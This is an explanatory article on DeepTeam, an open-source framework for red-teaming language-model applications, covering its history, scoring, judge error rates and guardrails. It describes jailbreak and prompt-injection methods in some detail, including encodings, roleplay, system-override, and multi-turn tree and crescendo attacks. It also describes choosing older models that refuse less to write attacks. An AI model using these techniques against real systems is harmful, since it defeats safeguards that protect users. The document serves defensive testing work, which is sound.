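# DeepTeam: Confident AI's open-source red-teaming framework for language model applications

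## What DeepTeam is, where it came from and who uses it

DeepTeam is an open-source Python library for red teaming applications that run on large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Confident AI, a company that sells tools for testing such applications, released it in 2025. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term comes from the military by way of computer security. For language models, *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean drawing undesirable behaviour out of a model by interacting with it, usually in conversation. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide by the security firm NVISO, divides the work into security testing and content testing, and DeepTeam covers both. An assistant would fail a security test by handing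 over another customer's records, and a content test by insulting its users.

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. The attacker can type it into the chat or plant it in a web page or document that the model will read later. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. The damage either can do depends on what the application can access. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers, so an attacker can plant an injection in a document, and private documents can leak. An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps, for example to query a database, send an email or run a shell command, so a successful attack on it can lead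 to harmful actions as well as harmful text.

A DeepTeam user chooses which kinds of unsafe behaviour, or vulnerabilities, to test for and writes a short function, the model callback, that passes text to the target application and returns its reply. A language model acting as the simulator model writes the attacks, and one acting as the evaluation model judges each reply as safe or unsafe. DeepTeam then reports a pass rate for each vulnerability. The target can be a chatbot, a retrieval system, an agent or a bare model, according to Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*. The company recommends the library to engineers and specialist red teamers, and its paid platform to compliance officers and product managers.

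### From DeepEval to version 1.0

Red teaming began as a feature of DeepEval, Confident AI's older library for checking qualities of a model's output such as correctness and relevance. Confident AI's *Red-Teaming LLMs* documents a class called RedTeamer that wrote hostile prompts, modified them, collected the target's replies and judged them. RedTeamer used GPT-4o by default, so the page dates from May 2024 or later. DeepTeam keeps those four steps and mainly changes what the user has to supply. RedTeamer required a description of the target's purpose and a copy of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and the user had to wrap the target in one of DeepEval's model classes. DeepTeam can start from the callback alone, on the reasoning that a malicious user would not have a description of the system either.

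Confident AI created the DeepTeam repository on 5 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*. The founders, signing as Jeffrey and Kritin, announced it on 29 May on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In the post, *DeepTeam* (jeffreyip, 2025), they explained why they built it as a separate package from DeepEval. DeepEval's users were writing something close to unit tests, which check known inputs against a standard and depend on accurate metrics and good datasets. Attack testing depends on tools that generate and track attacks, and users found the move from "Did this pass?" to "How can this break?" confusing. The founders therefore put the attack tools in a new package for safety teams, which uses DeepEval for judging.

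The founders were fairly open about DeepTeam's limits. It treats the target as a black box, so it can detect that the target revealed personal data, but not whether the data came from a tool call or the model's training data. Model providers' safety filters also sometimes block DeepTeam from generating attacks, which the founders had seen especially with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. They advised setting an option that skips the errors.

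Confident AI released version 1.0.0 on 12 November 2025. In the release notes, titled *First Stable Release*, the company reports more than 50 vulnerabilities and more than 20 attack methods, up from "40+" and "10+" in June 2025. GitHub still marked 1.0.0 as the latest release in May 2026, although developers had made 237 changes to the code since then. PyPI, the Python package index, is a better guide to versions and offered 1.0.9 by August 2026.

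### Adoption

Ecosyste.ms recorded 256 GitHub stars and 40 forks for DeepTeam on 5 June 2025. Two weeks later, sidmurali23 (2025), a member of the Confident AI team, reported in *Show HN* that it had gained 400 stars over the previous month. AppSec Santa's *DeepTeam*, an undated entry in a security-tool directory, lists 1,300 stars, 187 forks and a latest release from November 2025. By 9 June 2026, DeepTeam had about 1,900 stars, more than seven times as many as a year earlier. Promptfoo, a rival tool, has over 17,000, according to AppSec Santa's *Promptfoo alternatives*.

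A star is a bookmark that takes one click and no installation, so 1,900 stars could mean many regular users or very few. A fork is a copy of the code under another account, and it can sit unchanged. Genezio's *deepteam* is a fork with no releases of its own. Downloads would be a closer measure of use, but Confident AI gives no download figure in the README or the release notes. PyPI's logs also mix different installers, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains how to filter for pip, the standard one. Even then, an automated build server may download a package again for every test, so a single team can generate thousands of downloads a month, while a company with its own internal mirror barely appears in the logs.

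Mentions elsewhere add little. Ten of the community-edited "awesome" lists on GitHub include DeepTeam, and the trade site Help Net Security ran a short notice, *DeepTeam*, that describes the features without testing them. The sample code in AppSec Santa's directory entry is built around a "create_target" function and looks nothing like the interface that Confident AI documents, so whoever wrote the entry had probably not run the library. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) name PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and Meta's Purple Llama CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted frameworks and leave out DeepTeam. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing product, but that gives them no obvious reason to omit DeepTeam while naming four other rivals.

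Confident AI names no organisation that uses DeepTeam in the README, the release notes or either Hacker News post. Its sales page for red teaming, *Red Team Every Release. Not Every Quarter*, shows the logos of Panasonic, Lego, Samsung and others under the words "trusted by 500+ leading AI companies". The same logos and number appear on the company's page about DeepEval, so they refer to its customers in general. The testimonials on the red-teaming page don't mention attacks; they describe faster improvement cycles at Finom, hours of manual evaluation saved at Amdocs and voice simulations at Humach. On this evidence, people in the field have heard of DeepTeam, but whether any large organisation relies on it is unknown.

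### The licence, the paid platform and usage data

DeepTeam has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code. jeffreyip said the licence would stay the same "for now, and probably in the foreseeable future too". A later change would not affect versions people already have.

Confident AI makes its money from a hosted platform of the same name, and DeepTeam leads customers towards it. In mid-2025, Confident AI's *LLM Red Teaming for Enterprise* urged organisations to try DeepTeam before considering the paid offering, which was then in beta. The platform's red teaming was still in private beta in January 2026, when Confident AI's *Quickstart* told customers to ask their representative for a special build of DeepTeam because the open-source one could not connect to the platform. By October 2026, according to Confident AI's *Introduction to AI Red Teaming*, customers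 could run tests in the browser without code or from Python with DeepTeam. The company calls the browser option more comprehensive. The Python option lacks the platform's custom test frameworks and its severity scores on CVSS, the security industry's standard scale for rating flaws.

The free library includes the attacks and tests, along with classes for writing new ones, and can export the results to tables or files. The platform adds scheduled runs, dashboards, audit logs and compliance reports, and it can test any application that has a web endpoint. Red teaming on the platform requires an Enterprise contract at a negotiated price, Ip notes in *5 Best AI Red Teaming Tools to Find AI Security Vulnerabilities*, which ranks the company's own platform first and DeepTeam fifth.

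Confident AI describes the relationship somewhat inconsistently. According to the sales page, DeepTeam "powers our platform", but Ip writes that neither tool requires the other, and one page of the Confident AI documentation imports the red-teaming functions from DeepEval. Ip also lists the lack of any runtime defence as a drawback of DeepTeam, but the README advertises seven "production-ready" guardrails, which are classifiers that screen an application's inputs and outputs while it is in use. The README is the better guide to what the package contains, since Ip's article is meant to sell the platform.

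DeepTeam's code runs locally, as Confident AI advertises, but by default it sends test text to OpenAI. *Quick Introduction* explains that the library needs a key for OpenAI's models, which write the attacks and judge the replies, unless the user substitutes another model. If the target application leaks a customer's address during a test, the provider of the judge model receives the address too. Users can avoid this only by running the judge model on their own hardware.

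The library also contains code that reports usage to Confident AI. The programmer elfrost, who publishes security scans of open-source projects, found keys in DeepTeam's telemetry file for PostHog, a product analytics service, and New Relic, which collects performance traces (*confident-ai/deepteam*, 2026). Both keys can only be used to send data, so their presence in public code is normal. It is less clear whether DeepTeam sends data by default. elfrost calls the telemetry "opt-in" but mentions "opt-out checks" in the same sentence, then writes that any installation posts traces to Confident AI's New Relic account.

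In DeepEval, ERROR_REPORTING, the setting elfrost cites as the gate, turns on only crash reports, according to *19 reference appendix*, a set of published notes on the library. Usage telemetry there runs unless the user turns it off. If DeepTeam copies DeepEval, its parent, its telemetry is also on by default. Confident AI's *Data Privacy* page, which does not cover DeepTeam, lists what DeepEval sends: event and metric names, whether the code runs in a notebook, the type of local storage, a random identifier and the public IP address. The company offers an opt-out variable and says PostHog is now the only recipient.

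Theory Delta's *DeepEval silently exfiltrated trace data on import* (2026) reports that older versions of DeepEval began sending a program's trace data to New Relic as soon as the program imported them, regardless of what monitoring the developer had set up. Traces can contain user queries and secrets. Theory Delta is a small site, but it cites a public bug report in which other users reproduced the problem. Confident AI removed the behaviour in December 2025, but DeepTeam's telemetry file still held a New Relic key six months later. That does not prove that DeepTeam does the same thing, but it is a reason for a team with confidential traces to read the file, or block the connection, before running the library next to real data.

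In the rest of elfrost's scan, automated tools raised 48 findings, none critical, and elfrost judged that none was a real flaw in the code that users run. Most concerned the documentation website or outdated dependencies, which the project already uses an automatic service to update. The scan helps show whether DeepTeam is safe to install, but it doesn't measure how well DeepTeam finds weaknesses in other systems.

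### Comparison with garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Three better-known open-source tools do similar work. Leon Derczynski and others built garak, which is now an Nvidia project. Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT. OpenAI acquired Promptfoo in March 2026 and left its core open source. OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents the open-source version as the free option alongside an enterprise product, and Confident AI has a similar arrangement with DeepTeam. The table draws on Derczynski and colleagues for garak and on Dheekonda and colleagues for PyRIT and Promptfoo.

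| Tool | How a user runs it | Where the attacks come from | What judges the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTeam | Python code, or a configuration file | A language model writes them during the run | A language model, pass or fail |
| garak | Command line, or Python code | Mostly stored prompts; some probes generate new ones | Keyword rules and trained classifiers |
| PyRIT | Python code | Conversation strategies, plus converters that rewrite prompts | Language models, a Microsoft content filter or custom logic |
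| Promptfoo | Configuration file | Plugins that generate them | Automated grading |

DeepTeam differs most from garak. A garak probe holds prompts aimed at one known weakness, up to thousands in a run, and a matching detector checks the replies for signs of success, such as the phrase "successfully jailbroken". Because the prompts are stored and the rules are fixed, runs are easy to compare and need no paid model as judge. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a keyword rule catches a single known failure and misses unfamiliar ones, so they added trained classifiers. DeepTeam generates new attacks and uses a general-purpose judge, so it can test topics that nobody wrote prompts for. However, its attacks differ from run to run unless the user saves them, and the score depends on how the judge rates each reply.

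PyRIT can attack through audio, images and video as well as text, while the callback in DeepTeam's documentation takes and returns text. Promptfoo is the closest to DeepTeam in method, and the choice between them may depend mainly on whether a team prefers to write configuration files or Python.

DeepTeam's founders presented ease of use as its main advantage. In the launch post, jeffreyip called garak comprehensive but said it required users to follow command-line rules and set up environments, and was hard to "pick apart" for anyone who wants to build their own testing pipeline. jeffreyip described DeepTeam as "modular, lightweight, and code friendly".

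Garak's developers, Derczynski and colleagues, call it comparatively easy to use and highly extensible. It is a Python framework under the same Apache licence, and its target can be any Python function that takes text and returns text, as DeepTeam's callback does. A new attack requires one new probe object. This design does not support the suggestion that garak is hard to build on. The complaint about the command line has more support, since Dheekonda and colleagues also describe garak as a tool that an operator configures and runs from there, though they too are promoting an alternative. Neither garak's developers nor its critics timed anyone doing the same job in both tools.

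DeepTeam plausibly takes less work than garak for one task, testing for a risk that the developer defines. In garak, the developer has to supply the prompts, or code that generates them, and a detector that recognises failure. In DeepTeam, a name and a list of types can be enough, because the library fills in a default template and models write the prompts and judge the responses. The developer then has to check whether those prompts and judgements fit the intended risk.

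## How a test run works and how it is scored

A developer starts a run by calling DeepTeam's red_team function with a model callback and a list of vulnerabilities. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its support chatbot shows racial or gender bias, and whether it will insult customers. In DeepTeam, race and gender are types of the bias vulnerability, and insults are a type of the toxicity vulnerability. If the developer asks for five attacks for each of these three types, the run produces 15 test cases.

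The simulator model first writes baseline attacks, which DeepTeam's *Vulnerabilities Introduction* describes as the simplest form of attack. A baseline attack might be a direct question about which ethnic group is worst at repaying loans. An attack method then alters the prompt, for instance by setting it in a role-play. DeepTeam sends the altered prompt to the callback, which returns the chatbot's reply. Using instructions specific to the vulnerability, the evaluation model scores the reply 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe and gives a short reason. In two sample test cases from Confident AI, the target receives a request for help with a violent crime and scores 1 for refusing and 0 for supplying a guide.

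Suppose the chatbot passes all five attacks on race and three of the five on gender. Its pass rate on bias is then 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The risk assessment also gives the rate for each type, which is 1.0 for race and 0.6 for gender. DeepTeam counts an application as vulnerable if any reply shows the unsafe behaviour, so this chatbot counts as vulnerable to bias even though it passed most of the tests. The score doesn't measure severity, so a clumsy stereotype and an outright slur each count as one failure. To tell them apart, the developer has to read the replies, which DeepTeam stores with the scores and reasons.

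### Settings and defaults

DeepTeam generates one attack per vulnerability type by default, so the bank would have had three test cases instead of 15 if the developer had not changed attacks_per_vulnerability_type. OpenAI models write the attacks and judge the responses by default, but the developer can replace either with any model that DeepEval supports.

Developers can use an optional setting, target_purpose, to tell the simulator model what the application is for. An early README from Confident AI includes a sample prompt for generating attacks based on this purpose, or on the stock phrase "business logic security" if the developer gives none. A purpose such as "answers questions about personal loans" should therefore produce attacks about borrowers, while a run without one would produce attacks about race and gender in general.

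DeepTeam runs its model calls concurrently unless the developer turns that off, and the max_concurrent setting caps how many run at once. Concurrency only doubles the speed of an assessment in the documentation's example, although the stated gain is ninefold. The example has two types and three steps (write, send, judge), so six calls in a row become three rounds of two. A ninefold gain would take nine types. If the developer chooses to skip errors, each skipped attack leaves the run with one test case fewer than requested.

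DeepTeam writes new attacks for each run by default, which makes two runs hard to compare. Early users complained that they lost their progress between tests, jeffreyip wrote at the launch, so the founders added a way to reuse attacks. The developer runs the test through the RedTeamer class, which keeps the test cases and takes its name from DeepEval. Setting reuse_simulated_test_cases to true on the next run sends the same cases again. If the bank rewrites its system prompt after the two gender failures, it can repeat the same 15 prompts and know that a better pass rate did not come from easier attacks. The improvement could still be luck, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The new system prompt may also handle those 15 prompts but fail on others, so a run with new attacks is worth doing as well.

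### The vulnerability classes

Confident AI lists 35 built-in vulnerabilities in the README for version 1.0.9, in six groups. The groups only organise the documentation, and a few placements are odd. For example, code execution is under safety, but shell injection is under security.

| Group | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | PII leakage (revealing personal information); prompt leakage (revealing the system prompt or secrets in it) |
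| Responsible AI | Bias; toxicity; child protection; ethics; fairness (worse outcomes for some groups) |
| Security | BFLA, BOLA and RBAC (failures of access control); debug access (reaching developer-only modes); shell injection and SQL injection (running an attacker's system commands or database queries); SSRF, or server-side request forgery (making the application's server contact internal systems); tool metadata poisoning (corrupting the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do); cross-context retrieval (fetching data that should be kept separate, such as another customer's); system reconnaissance (mapping the application's design and configuration) |
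| Safety | Illegal activity; graphic content; personal safety (self-harm, harassment, dangerous advice); unexpected code execution |
| Business | Misinformation; intellectual property; competition (such as endorsing a competitor) |
| Agentic | Goal theft (extracting or redirecting an agent's objectives); recursive hijacking (getting an agent to keep rewriting its own goals); excessive agency (acting beyond its authority); robustness (relying too much on the input, or letting a prompt take over); indirect instruction (obeying commands hidden in retrieved content); tool orchestration abuse (exploiting the order of tool calls); agent identity and trust abuse (impersonating an agent); inter-agent communication compromise (forging messages between agents); autonomous agent drift (straying from the goal over time); exploit tool agent (turning a tool to an unintended use); external system abuse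 (attacking outside services through the agent) |

The three access-control abbreviations come from web security. NVISO built a deliberately weak chatbot that could look up the weather, fetch company documents and send email, and gave its test user permission only for the weather. Broken function-level authorisation (BFLA) would let that user send an email anyway. Broken object-level authorisation (BOLA) would let a user who is allowed to fetch documents fetch someone else's. Role-based access control (RBAC) ties permissions to a role such as administrator, and an attacker bypasses it by getting the application to treat them as having that role. NVISO's chatbot was vulnerable to this because no code checked permissions. The application gave the model the user's role and relied on it to refuse requests that the role didn't permit.

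Confident AI advertises "50+" vulnerabilities but lists 35, and it does not explain the difference. The larger figure is most likely a count of types, the subdivisions within each vulnerability class. The DeepTeam release notes give seven headings as examples, most of them split into types such as gender bias or session leaks, and end with "And 40+ more". Adding 40 to the seven headings gives 47, while adding 40 to the 12 types and the two headings without types gives 54. The documentation also names more than 30 types for just 14 of the classes, and each of the other 21 has at least one, so there are more than 50 types in total. A buyer comparing DeepTeam with another tool should compare the lists rather than the totals, since the documentation uses "vulnerability" for a whole class in one place and for a type in another.

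Confident AI advises users to select tests rather than run them all. It suggests choosing based on whether they are worried about the model itself, such as bias learned in training, or the system around it, such as an agent that can access customer records.

### Custom vulnerabilities

Each built-in vulnerability has its own judge. For a custom vulnerability, DeepTeam builds the judge from a criterion that the developer writes in plain language. The documentation gives the example of a bias test with the types "age" and "height" and a criterion that the system should not favour a particular age or height. The evaluation model grades each reply against that criterion, much as GEval, DeepEval's general-purpose metric, uses a model to grade text against a written standard.

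The criterion has to cover ambiguous cases, and one sentence often isn't enough. If a theme park's chatbot turns a child away from a roller coaster, it is treating people differently by height, and the example criterion doesn't specify whether that counts as bias. The developer would have to add that safety limits are acceptable, then read some of the verdicts to check that the evaluation model applies the exception.

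### How much a pass proves

An application that withstands an attack once may fail the next time. Suppose the bank's chatbot shows gender bias in 10% of attempts to elicit it, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt, DeepTeam's default, then misses the fault 90% of the time. The chance that five attempts all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The developer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the chatbot fails only 1% of the time, the developer needs 299 attempts.

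Five passes out of five on race are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. An application that failed 45% of attempts would still pass all five about one time in 20. The overall score of 0.8 on bias is similarly imprecise. If all ten attempts had the same chance of passing, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%.

Running 29 attacks for each of the more than 50 types would take roughly 1,500 test cases, each requiring a reply from the target and a verdict from the evaluation model. The bank could test its three types just as thoroughly with 87 test cases. Even then, the test may be less thorough than the arithmetic suggests, because one simulator model writing 29 prompts on the same theme is likely to repeat itself, and near-copies are not independent attempts.

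### What the text of a reply cannot show

The founders acknowledged at launch that DeepTeam cannot tell where leaked data came from. The same problem affects tests of tool use, as an example from NVISO's experiment with Promptfoo, which also has a model grade the replies, shows. One attack asked the chatbot to fetch a spreadsheet of airline contract rates that the user had no permission to see. The grader marked a failure because the chatbot claimed to have retrieved real content, but the text it gave was about booking procedures and passport checks and contained no rates. Nobody could tell from the reply alone whether the model had called the document tool or made the document up. An unauthorized tool call would require a permission check in the code, while a made-up document would be an accuracy problem.

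The opposite mistake would be more serious. An agent could send a forbidden email and then reply that it cannot send emails, and a judge given only the reply would pass the agent.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, excluded data leakage from the tests of their attack framework for a related reason. They argue that a faithful test needs a deployment where real secrets might exist, because otherwise the test only measures what the model invents. The bank could approximate this by putting a fictitious customer with a unique account number into a test database. If the number appeared in a reply, the developer would know the chatbot had not made it up, but not which tool had fetched it.

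More recent documentation covers more than the text of the reply. In Confident AI's *Red Team Using DeepEval*, the callback returns the reply along with the retrieved passages and the names of the tools called. The developer's code has to fill in those fields, and a tool's name does not show whether the user had permission to use it. According to Confident AI's *Trace-Level Detections*, customers on the Enterprise plan can also have the platform scan each recorded step of the application after a test.

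### How often model judges are wrong

Confident AI gives no error rate for the evaluation model in its quickstart or its guide to the vulnerabilities. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people checked other model judges' verdicts on safety tasks. For *SARSteer* (2025), which is about making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, annotators labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one person checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply from an agent with a memory of earlier work and one from the agent without it. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies. The approximate totals in the last row of the table are calculated from the precision that study reports.

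| Study | Safe replies judged unsafe | Unsafe replies judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (17%) | 2 of 177 (1%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (5%) | 4 of 83 (5%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) |

False alarms outnumber misses in the first three rows. In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative, but the judge marked the reply as harmful because of its topic. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 14% would give an application that never misbehaved a pass rate of about 0.86. In the last row, the judge missed 26 harmful replies, most often because the harm was subtle. Its pass rates could therefore hide real faults, so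 a developer can't assume that a judge errs on the side of caution.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automatic judges. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. One automatic judge flagged replies as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of those replies. They found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies. The judges' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 59%, where guessing would get 50%.

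That overstates the problem for an ordinary DeepTeam run. Every reply in the sample had already triggered one judge, so the easy cases were gone, and the four judges were specialised safety models, not the general-purpose models DeepTeam uses. The 22% is more worrying. Some of the attacks tried thousands of variations, and each one gave the first judge another chance to raise a false alarm. Any attack method that keeps trying until a judge reports success carries some of the same risk.

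General-purpose judges also disagree with each other. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges, including GPT-4o-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, replies to about 350 prompts. Most of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence and similar harms. Unlike the other judges, Haiku marked most of the replies to the advice and decision prompts as unsafe, explaining that a model should not give such advice. Switching the evaluation model could therefore sharply change the bank's pass rate even if the chatbot stayed the same, so a developer comparing two runs should use the same evaluation model for both.

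The researchers also translated the replies into five languages to test whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Command-A gave matching safety verdicts on the advice questions 98.7% of the time, but it called almost everything safe and scored only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most judges were more consistent on violence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so they could measure the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

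A newer judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, did better in *Is it my preference?* (October 2026). It reviewed 35 posts and tool descriptions for security problems and agreed with the final human labels on 90% of the posts and 88% of the descriptions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 90% and 92%, respectively. The judge's performance was close to human, but the sample is so small that a single post changes the result for posts by ten points.

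In a small run, one wrong verdict can change the pass rate considerably. NVISO's test first showed a pass rate of 93.33%, which fell to 86.66% after a manual review found a failure that the grader had missed. Those percentages correspond to 15 test cases, as many as in the bank's run, so the review raised the number of known failures from one to two. The developer should read the passes as well as the failures, which takes a few minutes for 15 replies.

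### Guardrails for use after a test

After a test finds a weakness, a developer can add DeepTeam's seven guardrails. They screen for toxicity, prompt injection, private data, illegal activity, hallucination (invented facts), off-topic requests and cybersecurity attacks. Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails*, which describes an older version of the guardrails in DeepEval, lists SQL injection, shell commands and attempts to get round the limits of a user's role as cybersecurity attacks.

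Each guard is another model acting as a judge. Confident AI's *LLM Guardrails for Data Leakage, Prompt Injection, and More* explains that a yes-or-no verdict needs only one call to the model, whereas DeepEval's more complex metrics need several and would keep users waiting. A guard returns 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, the reverse of a test score.

Confident AI reports no measured accuracy for any of the seven guards. It warns in its article that five guards, each 90% accurate, would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time. This assumes that each guard wrongly flags one safe message in ten and that the guards err independently. On the same assumptions, all seven would interrupt 52% of harmless exchanges. The 90% figure is only an illustration. The article is also imprecise about the product. It demonstrates guards for jailbreaking, code injection and bias that are not among the seven in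 the README, and its sample code for catching leaked data calls the toxicity guard.

The bank can check the guards by repeating the test with them switched on, but the evaluation model may miss the same things the guards miss. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the four judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others got a reply wrong. Using a different evaluation model may not be enough to avoid this, so someone at the bank should also read a sample of the replies the guards let through.

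## How the attack methods change a prompt

The vulnerability in a DeepTeam test determines what harm to look for, and the attack method changes how the request is worded or staged. Suppose the simulator model tests for gender bias by writing a parent's question about which career would suit their daughter. A biased reply might recommend nursing because she is a girl, instead of asking what she enjoys. An attack method could translate the question, encode it or have a character in a play ask it, and the evaluation model would still check the reply for gender bias.

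According to DeepTeam's *Attacks Introduction*, a developer can combine any attack method with any vulnerability. Version 1.0.9 has 27 methods and more than 50 vulnerability types, which makes over 1,350 pairings. A developer who writes a custom vulnerability can use all 27 methods on it without writing more code.

Some pairings make little sense, though. Prompt probing tries to extract details of the system prompt, so it suits a test for prompt leakage far better than a test for bias. Permission escalation matters mainly where the application gives some users more rights than others. Encodings help an attacker get forbidden words past a filter, but the career question contains none.

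### Single-turn methods

Twenty-two of the 27 methods are single-turn. They change the baseline attack before it reaches the target application and don't use the reply. The table groups them by what they change, based on Confident AI's one-line descriptions in the README.

| What changes | Methods |
|---|---|
| The characters | ROT13; Base64; leetspeak; character stream (one character at a time) |
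| The language or form | Multilingual; adversarial poetry; math problem; linguistic confusion (ambiguous wording) |
| Who seems to be asking, and how | Roleplay; authority escalation; permission escalation; system override (posing as a system command); emotional manipulation |
| The surrounding text | Context flooding (burying the request in harmless text); embedded instruction JSON; context poisoning (false background); synthetic context injection (invented system context) |
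| The task or instructions | Prompt injection; goal redirection; input bypass (claiming an exception to the checks); prompt probing; gray box (using partial knowledge of the system) |

ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "daughter" becomes "qnhtugre". Base64, which programmers use to send data as plain text, turns the same word into "ZGF1Z2h0ZXI=". Leetspeak swaps letters for similar-looking symbols, as in "d4ught3r". These encodings follow fixed rules, so they need no model and give the same result every time. A filter that searches for particular words will miss the encoded versions, but a language model may still understand them.

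If the model doesn't understand an encoded question, the developer learns very little from the test. The examples in Confident AI's *Attack Enhancement Strategies*, part of the older DeepEval documentation, contain only the encoded question, with no instruction to decode it. A chatbot that says it cannot read the message has shown no bias and should pass.

In *SoK* (2025, revised 2026), Hong, Wu and colleagues measured this effect with other attacks. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of 11 models, first in plain form and then rewritten by 16 attack methods. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but an average of only 25% of the rewritten ones. Sometimes a model answered the plain request but could not understand it when it was written as reversed text or computer code. A developer who gets a high pass rate from encoded attacks should therefore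 test the plain requests too.

For methods such as role play, the simulator model rewrites the prompt, usually in a single pass. It might turn the career question into a scene in which a father in a play advises his daughter. Translation puts the question into a less widely spoken language, because many filters focus on English. Poetry expresses the question in verse and metaphor, and authority escalation attributes it to someone powerful, such as a head teacher who demands an answer. The JSON method places it inside a realistic data record in JSON, a format programs use to exchange information.

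A model's rewrites vary between attempts and can lose the intent of the original prompt. In Confident AI's example of the gray-box method, a question about committing a violent crime becomes a passage about historical re-enactments and film effects. A target could respond helpfully to that passage without saying anything dangerous. The developer has to read the rewritten prompts to tell whether a test passed because the application was safe or because the rewrite failed.

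### When the simulator model refuses

A simulator model with safety training may refuse to write an attack. DeepTeam can retry a one-pass rewrite up to five times. In DeepTeam's documentation, Confident AI also advises developers to use a "powerful but older model", such as GPT-4o-mini. It gave the same advice about GPT-3.5 in DeepEval's documentation. The likely reason is that newer models have had more training to refuse such work. An older model may also write less convincing attacks, but Confident AI publishes no figures on how a model's age affects refusals or the quality of attacks.

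In ABJAttack, a helper model writes a role description as part of the attack. Hong and colleagues tested it with four different helpers, each of which made 100 attempts against Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Model writing the attack | Refusals | Success rate, all attempts | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 42% | 49% |
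| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 27% | 27% |

GPT-4o-mini refused only slightly less often than the much newer GPT-5.2, and its attacks worked about equally well. Vicuna, an early open chat model without strong refusal training, never refused, and its attacks worked best. Qwen3-8B also never refused, but its attacks worked worst, so a compliant model can still be a poor attacker. The experiment covers one attack method and one target, which is too little evidence for choosing a simulator model for DeepTeam.

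Only 18 requests succeeded with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, but at least one of the four helper models succeeded on 88% of all requests. A developer who repeats a DeepTeam run with a second simulator model may therefore find faults that the first run missed.

Retries help most when refusals are random. If a model refused 14% of the time and each attempt were independent, it would refuse six times in a row in about one in 130,000 cases. But a model that refuses to write about child abuse will probably refuse every time, so the test may be least thorough for the most serious harms.

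Shen and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to write their attacks because developers can switch off its adjustable content filters. They argue that if a filter weakened the attacks, the results would look the same as if the target had resisted them. DeepTeam users face the same problem if a weakened attack still reaches the target and the test counts as a pass.

### Multi-turn methods

The other five methods hold a conversation with the target application and use its replies to choose the next message. Vongthongsri's *How to Jailbreak LLMs One Step at a Time* describes the basic loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply out of ten and suggests how to improve the prompt. The attacker then uses both to write its next attempt. The score only guides the attack, and DeepTeam separately grades the finished conversation as a pass or fail.

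Vongthongsri, a co-founder of Confident AI, demonstrates the loop on a toy financial adviser. The judge in the sample code has to suggest improvements to the prompt, but it receives the adviser's reply without the prompt. The code always runs three rounds, even if the first succeeds. According to DeepTeam's documentation, the framework's own multi-turn methods stop when the target produces harmful output or the conversation reaches a set limit.

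The DeepEval documentation gives more detail on three of the methods, though Confident AI may have changed them since:

- **Linear jailbreaking** follows a single line of attack. Each new prompt builds on the target's last reply, and a judge evaluates each attempt. It ends at the maximum number of rounds or when the attacker model produces what Confident AI calls a "non-compliant attack", which probably means a refusal.
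- **Tree jailbreaking** tries several variations of the attack at once. It scores them, drops the weak branches and writes new variations of the strong ones until it runs out of time. The most successful branch becomes the result.
- **Crescendo jailbreaking** opens with harmless questions and becomes more direct in small steps. If the target refuses, the method goes back and tries a modified question. The developer can limit both the number of rounds and the number of times it goes back.

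Confident AI calls its attacks "research-backed" but names no papers in the README. Linear jailbreaking closely resembles PAIR, a 2023 method. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, documentation for another tool, describes PAIR as refining one prompt using a judge's feedback. Tree jailbreaking resembles TAP, which adds a branching search to the same idea. Both PAIR and TAP keep sending the target improved versions of one prompt rather than holding a continuous conversation with it.

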